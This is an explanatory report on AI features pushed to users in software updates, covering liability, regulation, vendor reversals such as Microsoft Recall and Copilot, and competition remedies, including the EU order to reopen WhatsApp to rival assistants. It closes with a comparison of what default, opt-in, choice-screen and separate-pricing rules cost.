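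Regulators still expect customers to know what their software does. In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the data protection rules for EU institutions. One reason was that the Commission hadn't specified clearly enough what data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The supervisor closed the case in 2025 after the Commission and Microsoft made changes. Unlike a small business such as a caterer, the Commission had lawyers who could renegotiate with Microsoft.

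The GDPR may help a customer who has lost only money, because it covers financial loss and distress as well as injury. If the caterer and the vendor were both responsible for an infringement, she could claim the full amount from either. She would have to show that they broke the GDPR, perhaps by keeping inaccurate data about her, and that this caused her loss. The EU is still negotiating changes to the GDPR, according to White & Case.

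Vendors of AI note-takers may try to pass their privacy duties to users. In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, which makes a note-taker, in a federal court in California. He alleges that the note-taker recorded him on a call without his consent, although he didn't have an Otter account. According to his complaint, the company leaves it to account holders to get permission from everyone else in the meeting. Account holders can ask for permission if they invited the note-taker themselves, but they may not know they need to if the vendor switched it on.

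### US banks and federal agencies

In guidance from June 2023, the three main US federal banking regulators told banks that using a third party does not reduce their responsibility to operate safely and follow the law. They expect a bank to plan, examine a supplier before choosing it, negotiate the contract, monitor the supplier and prepare for the end of the relationship. An AI feature that arrives in an update skips the first three steps, so the bank has to catch it through monitoring. The regulators also expect more care over critical activities, but a bank might not class its video-call software as critical until someone starts using its AI-generated notes to approve loans.

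A White House budget office memorandum on buying AI addresses pushed AI more directly. Issued in April 2025, it advises federal agencies to seek contract terms that require vendors to notify them before adding new AI features. Agencies could then decide whether to adopt a feature instead of receiving it in a silent update. But the memorandum uses a legal definition of AI systems that excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, so it may not cover the office software through which agencies are most likely to receive AI they didn't ask for.

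### The advantage of a vendor that can pay

Pushed AI has one clear advantage for accountability because its maker is usually a large company that is easy to find and has plenty of money. Suppose the caterer's event planner had instead installed a free note-taking extension from an unknown developer abroad. The customer could still sue the caterer, but the two of them might never find the developer. If volunteers had written the extension as free, non-commercial software, the Product Liability Directive wouldn't apply to them.

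Ability to pay also affects how careful companies are. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. A developer with €10,000 in assets can lose no more from a €10 million accident than from a €10,000 one, while a large software company could lose the full €10 million.

However, many of the tools that employees bring to work also come from large companies. The maker of ChatGPT is as easy to identify as Microsoft, even when an employee uses a personal account. Pushed features therefore have the greatest advantage over obscure extensions and apps, and only a small one over the most popular chatbots.

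A vendor's wealth also helps only those who can recover damages from it. The injured customer may be able to, under the Product Liability Directive. The caterer mostly can't, because its contract caps the vendor's liability. Nor can a customer who lost money because of a wrong date, unless data protection or national law gives her a claim. A liability cap also weakens Shavell's argument, since a vendor that can lose only €1,680 per customer has little more reason to be careful than a developer whose total assets are €1,680.

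## How pushed AI has been withdrawn or made optional

Vendors sometimes back down over an AI feature they have pushed, organisations sometimes forbid one, and competition authorities sometimes order a vendor to change its terms. These actions change whether the AI is on by default, who may use it, or which rivals can compete with it, but the AI itself is almost never discontinued.

### Vendors that backed down

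The clearest example is Recall, which Microsoft made optional before releasing it. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen. When Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024, the company planned to turn it on by default on a new line of laptops. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, then found that an early version stored the text from these screenshots in a file that malware could easily copy. On 7 June, Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on, and that it would protect the stored screenshots better. A week later it postponed the release, and most owners of these laptops didn't get Recall until April 2025.

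Complaints must have driven this retreat. Hardly anyone had used Recall yet, so low use can't explain it, and because Recall runs on the user's own computer, Microsoft saved little by leaving it off. The complaints were also unusually hard to dismiss, because other researchers could check the flaw themselves and a US government review had criticised Microsoft's security only weeks earlier.

Making Recall opt-in did not protect everyone the feature could affect. If someone sends a private message to a friend who has turned Recall on, the friend's computer may save a picture of it. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows version by default, which keeps its users' messages out of Recall even if they have never heard of the feature.

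Microsoft paused the automatic installation of its Microsoft 365 Copilot app but later resumed it. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that the app would install itself on Windows computers that already had Microsoft's office programs. The installation runs in the background, and administrators who don't want it have to opt out, according to Microsoft's guidance. On 16 March 2026, Microsoft updated its notice to say that it had temporarily disabled the automatic installation. It updated the notice again on 15 June, and installation resumed that month. Computers that had already received the app kept it during the pause, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft pauses automatic installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app*.

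Neowin gave two explanations for the pause. *Microsoft hits pause on forced Microsoft 365 Copilot rollout* suggested in March that complaints had caused it, while *Microsoft resumes forced Copilot app installation on some Windows PCs* (2026) attributed it to a technical issue. The technical issue is more likely, because Microsoft had already promised in its March update to share more news when installation resumed, and administrators still had to opt out if they didn't want the app when it returned.

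Microsoft doesn't install the app automatically for customers in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The most likely reason is EU competition law. The first notice about the app is dated 12 September 2025, the day the European Commission accepted Microsoft's promises in a case about bundling Teams, its meeting and chat program, with Office.

In June 2026, Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, presented a browser extension that removes Copilot's answers from Bing. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft's search lead unveils a Bing 'kill switch' for Copilot AI answers*, quotes him as saying that "not everyone wants AI for everything". Complaints explain the extension better than savings do. Microsoft saves a little computing power whenever someone turns the answers off, but few people will install an extension for this, and a company that mainly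 wanted to save money could have shown fewer answers to everyone. The concession is small because the answers stay on for everyone who doesn't install the extension.

In July, Microsoft gave people who organise Teams meetings a simpler way to turn off Copilot and two other AI tools, one of which summarises meetings. *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt* (Moore, 2026) attributes the change to a backlash. *Microsoft Teams just made it easier to shut down Copilot* (Endicott, 2026) describes it as a simplification and adds that organisers need a licence to use the control. "U-turn" is too strong, because participants who don't want AI in a meeting still depend on the organiser to turn it off.

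Microsoft went a little further in Windows 11. In November 2025, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, wrote that it was becoming an "agentic" operating system, meaning one in which AI carries out tasks for the user. He received many hostile replies. In March 2026, he said Microsoft would remove unnecessary Copilot buttons, starting with programs such as Notepad and Photos. Complaints probably mattered here too, but low use may also have made the buttons easier to give up. Microsoft hasn't published figures that would show whether it did.

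Mozilla faced a similar reaction in December 2025, when its new chief executive said that its Firefox browser would become a "modern AI browser". In February 2026, it added a single switch that blocks Firefox's AI features, including any that Mozilla adds later. This spares people from having to refuse each new feature separately, which most off switches require. However, someone who blocks everything may never hear about a feature they would have liked, such as automatic descriptions of images for blind readers, so Mozilla lets people keep individual features.

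Mozilla has more reason than Microsoft to listen to people who dislike AI. A Firefox user can install another browser in a few minutes, and many chose Firefox because they didn't want the browser that came with their computer. An accounting firm that dislikes Copilot buttons is unlikely to replace Windows because of them.

### Schools that banned AI and firms that reversed job cuts

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026), New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

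New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released it. The city lifted the block in May, when the schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote that early fears had led people to overlook what AI could do for students and teachers. The block was easy to impose and lift because ChatGPT was a website that students had to seek out, though they could get around the block with a phone.

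Schools will find it harder to keep out AI that is built into search engines and word processors. A district can tell students not to use it, but to remove it, the district has to find every program that contains AI and rely on the vendor to provide a way to turn it off. This search may be one of the ban's main benefits, since it makes the district list AI that it never decided to adopt. The ban's main drawback is that some students would have learned from the AI. A complete ban even blocks chatbots like the one in the Turkish experiment described earlier, which gave hints instead of answers and largely avoided harming students' exam results.

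Some firms have reversed job cuts they made because of AI. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the decision, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer them. In August, the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs and let the workers stay, but it also kept the bot. Reversing the cuts after about a month was probably much cheaper than doing so later, because the bank could keep people who already knew the work.

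In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it had largely stopped hiring. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but the assistant still handled most conversations.

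Both companies chose their AI rather than receiving it in an update, but their cases still show that replacing staff is the hardest part of a reversal. The bank could have switched off its bot in a day, but if it had waited a year, it would have had to find and train 45 people. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, 39 percent of business leaders said they had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55 percent of those said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. Leaders can regret redundancies without reversing them, so these figures don't show how many firms rehired anyone.

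### How rival assistants got back onto WhatsApp

Competition authorities have acted most forcefully against Meta, which owns WhatsApp. The case began as a complaint about pushed AI. In March 2025, Meta gave its assistant, Meta AI, a prominent position in WhatsApp and built it into the search bar, without users asking for it. On 30 July, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) announced that it was investigating whether Meta had abused a dominant position, and that its officials had inspected the offices of Meta's Italian subsidiary the day before. It suspected Meta of "imposing" the assistant on people instead of winning them over with a better product. It also saw a risk that users would become locked in, because Meta AI's answers seemed to become more useful as it collected information about them.

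A more urgent matter for the authorities arose on 15 October 2025, when Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from the business interface that companies use to connect their own systems to WhatsApp. OpenAI, Microsoft and others had used this interface to offer their assistants there. The ban covered only companies whose main offering was AI, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion" (wording quoted by the Italian Competition Authority), so an airline could still use a chatbot to answer passengers. It applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to assistants already on WhatsApp. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

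Italy was the first to order Meta to suspend the new terms while the investigation continued, as the Italian Competition Authority announced on 24 December in *Meta AI* (2025). Meta complied by letting rivals use WhatsApp in Italy for a fee, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*. Brazil's competition authority issued its own order on 12 January, but a court soon suspended it.

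The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, had opened its own investigation on 4 December and initially left Italy out. In February 2026 it warned Meta that it might impose a temporary order. Meta responded on 4 March by readmitting rivals elsewhere in Europe too, again for a fee. In *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026), the Commission took the preliminary view that the fee had the same effect as the ban. *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Meta offered a month of free access in May.

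This was not enough, and on 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October. Specifying the old terms closed the loophole Meta had used in Italy. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

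### Why the Commission did not wait

The Commission can issue a temporary order of this kind only if there appears at first sight to be an infringement and waiting for a final decision would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* notes that the Commission had used this power, in force since 2004, only once before, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

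The Commission argues that the harm could be lasting because the market for AI assistants is still forming. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, warned in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the market "could have tipped" by the end of the investigation, meaning that customers might have settled on one product for good. A fine in 2029 would not bring back a start-up that had closed in 2027. Ribera admitted that authorities had acted too slowly in earlier technology markets.

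The case for ordering Meta to give free access depends heavily on whether the harm from waiting could be repaired. Suppose a wrongful order would cost Meta 10, while failing to stop a real breach would let the market tip and cost consumers 50. The order is then worthwhile if the chance that Meta is breaking the law is more than one in six. If the Commission could repair most of the damage later, so that consumers lost only 5, it should wait unless that chance was above two in three. The same reasoning favours delaying an investment that a firm can't undo, but here the authority has to act to keep its options open.

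*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Meta objected that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would now use for free a product that smaller European businesses pay for. That is a reasonable complaint about OpenAI but a weaker defence of the ban, because Meta had itself given assistants free access until it changed the terms. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that Meta also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that letting them in for a fee restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments.

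The final case will probably depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp, PYMNTS reports. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and can survive without it, but a small company that offers its assistant mainly through messaging apps may not be able to. Half of the companies that complained were American, according to Ribera, but the argument about irreparable harm is strongest for the smallest companies, wherever they come from.

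ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July 2026, six months after the ban removed it, but only in the EEA (The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*). Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The main investigation has no deadline.

The order did not change Meta AI's place in WhatsApp's search bar. Users who prefer ChatGPT can now add it as a contact, but the order does nothing for those who want no assistant. Italy had been investigating that original complaint but closed its case on 8 June because the Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*). The Commission describes its case almost entirely in terms of rivals' access. It says all parts of the investigation are continuing, so it may still look at how Meta put its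 assistant on people's phones, but it has given no sign that it will.

### How earlier remedies worked

Authorities have been trying to undo bundles and defaults for more than 20 years, with mixed results. In 2004, the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft did so in 2005, at the same price as the full version. By April 2006, shops and distributors had ordered 1,787 copies, compared with 35.5 million of the full version. Buyers had no reason to choose a version with fewer features at the same price, especially when they could leave the media player unused.

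In the next case, the Commission required Microsoft, from March 2010, to show European users of its Internet Explorer browser a screen that offered rivals such as Firefox and Chrome. The screen's effect is hard to measure because Internet Explorer was losing users in other parts of the world too. Better evidence comes from Microsoft accidentally leaving the screen out of an update to Windows 7, which meant that about 15 million people didn't see it until July 2012. Mozilla estimated that Firefox lost between six and nine million downloads as a result. Mozilla had an interest in a high figure, and some of those people would have tried Firefox and gone back to their old browser, but the estimate suggests that the screen had some effect.

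The accident also shows that somebody has to keep checking that a remedy is still in place. The screen was missing for more than a year before Microsoft restored it, and the Commission fined the company €561 million.

Choice screens for search engines on Android phones have had very different effects in different places. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, compared interventions against Google in the EEA, Russia and Turkey. Google's share of searches fell by less than one percentage point in the EEA, but by more than ten in Russia and Turkey, where Yandex, a Russian search engine, was a strong alternative. In Russia, Google also had to offer the choice on phones that people already owned, rather than only on new ones as in the EEA. A choice screen can therefore have little effect where most people already prefer the default. The result was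 similar in the search experiment described earlier, in which Google users had to choose a search engine.

Separate pricing was tried again with Teams. Microsoft added Teams to its office suites in 2017, and a rival, Slack, complained to the Commission in July 2020. In a settlement the Commission accepted in September 2025, Microsoft promised to sell suites without Teams for €1 to €8 less per user per month, to let customers with existing contracts switch, and to make Teams work better with rivals' products. Unlike buyers in 2005, customers can now save money by choosing a suite without the added product. But by the time of the settlement, Teams had hundreds of millions of users, and many organisations had years of conversations and files in it. Neither Microsoft nor the Commission appears to have published how many customers have since dropped Teams.

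A US court has tried to act earlier with Google's assistant, Gemini. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. Although the case was about search, his September 2025 decision on remedies extended some of the restrictions to Gemini because he was concerned that Google could use the same methods for AI. Google can't sign exclusive deals to distribute Gemini or require phone makers to take it in order to get Google's app store. It can still pay phone makers to install Gemini, though Mehta later limited default deals to one year at a time. The restrictions help rivals compete for a place on the phone but don't cover Gemini in Gmail or Google's other products.

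The EU has gone further on Android. Hausfeld reports that on 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android's features as Google's own assistant has. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes. Again, the remedy gives people a better choice of assistant but leaves the existing one in place.

### What each remedy costs

Authorities and vendors can make a pushed feature easier to refuse in four main ways. They can leave it off by default, ask everyone to choose, charge for it separately, or let an administrator decide. Each option has drawbacks, including for people who would have liked the feature.

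The 100 users in the earlier example about defaults value a feature at amounts spread evenly from −$50 to +$50 a year. Suppose turning it on takes $10 worth of effort, and answering a question about it takes every user $2 worth.

| Rule | People with the feature | Its value to them | Effort by all 100 | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default, $30 to turn off | 80 | $800 | $600 | $200 |
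| On by default, $10 to turn off | 60 | $1,200 | $400 | $800 |
| Off by default, $10 to turn on | 40 | $1,200 | $400 | $800 |
| Everyone has to choose | 50 | $1,250 | $200 | $1,050 |

If the feature is off by default, the ten people who would have liked it a little lose only $50 between them, while the 40 people who turn it on spend $400 worth of effort. If refusing takes no more effort than accepting, neither default is better here, and just making the off switch easier to find gains $600.

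Opt-in rules are better if the people who dislike a feature dislike it much more than others like it, or if it affects people who have no say, as Recall does. They are worse for something most people want, such as security updates. With opt-in, people who never look at their settings also miss features they would have loved, and these could be the people AI would help most. For example, someone who struggles to read long letters may never find the button that summarises them.

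In the table, asking everyone is the best option unless answering takes more than $4.50 worth of effort. But the example assumes that people think about the question. A vendor that adds 20 AI features a year would have to ask 20 times, and many users would soon press whichever button closed the window. Questions work better when people already have an opinion. Most iPhone users refused tracking when Apple began requiring apps to ask permission in 2021, while few Google users want another search engine. Asking whether an assistant may read all of someone's email is probably more like asking about tracking.

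Separate pricing is the only one of the four that makes customers consider what a feature costs to supply. If the feature is priced at $20 a year, 30 of the 100 users buy it, and another 20 go without benefits worth $200 in total to them. This is a waste if supplying them costs the vendor nothing, but if it costs $20 each, they are right not to buy it. The media player case shows that the version without the feature has to be cheaper, and Microsoft's Classic plan in Australia shows that customers also have to know it exists.

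Administrator controls don't suit individual preferences well. If an administrator turns the feature off for all 100 people, the 50 who would have liked it lose $1,250 a year, and the other 50 are spared the same amount. Letting the administrator turn it on only for some teams would avoid part of that loss. The advantage of administrator control is that an administrator can consider things that no single user will, such as promises to clients and whether anyone is keeping logs.

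Even so, controls like the one for the Copilot app only let an administrator opt out. If nobody at an organisation reads Microsoft's notices, it gets the app anyway. If vendors instead delivered such features switched off, an administrator would have to decide to turn them on. Vendors would lose many users, and small firms without an administrator might wait years for a feature that would have saved them time.
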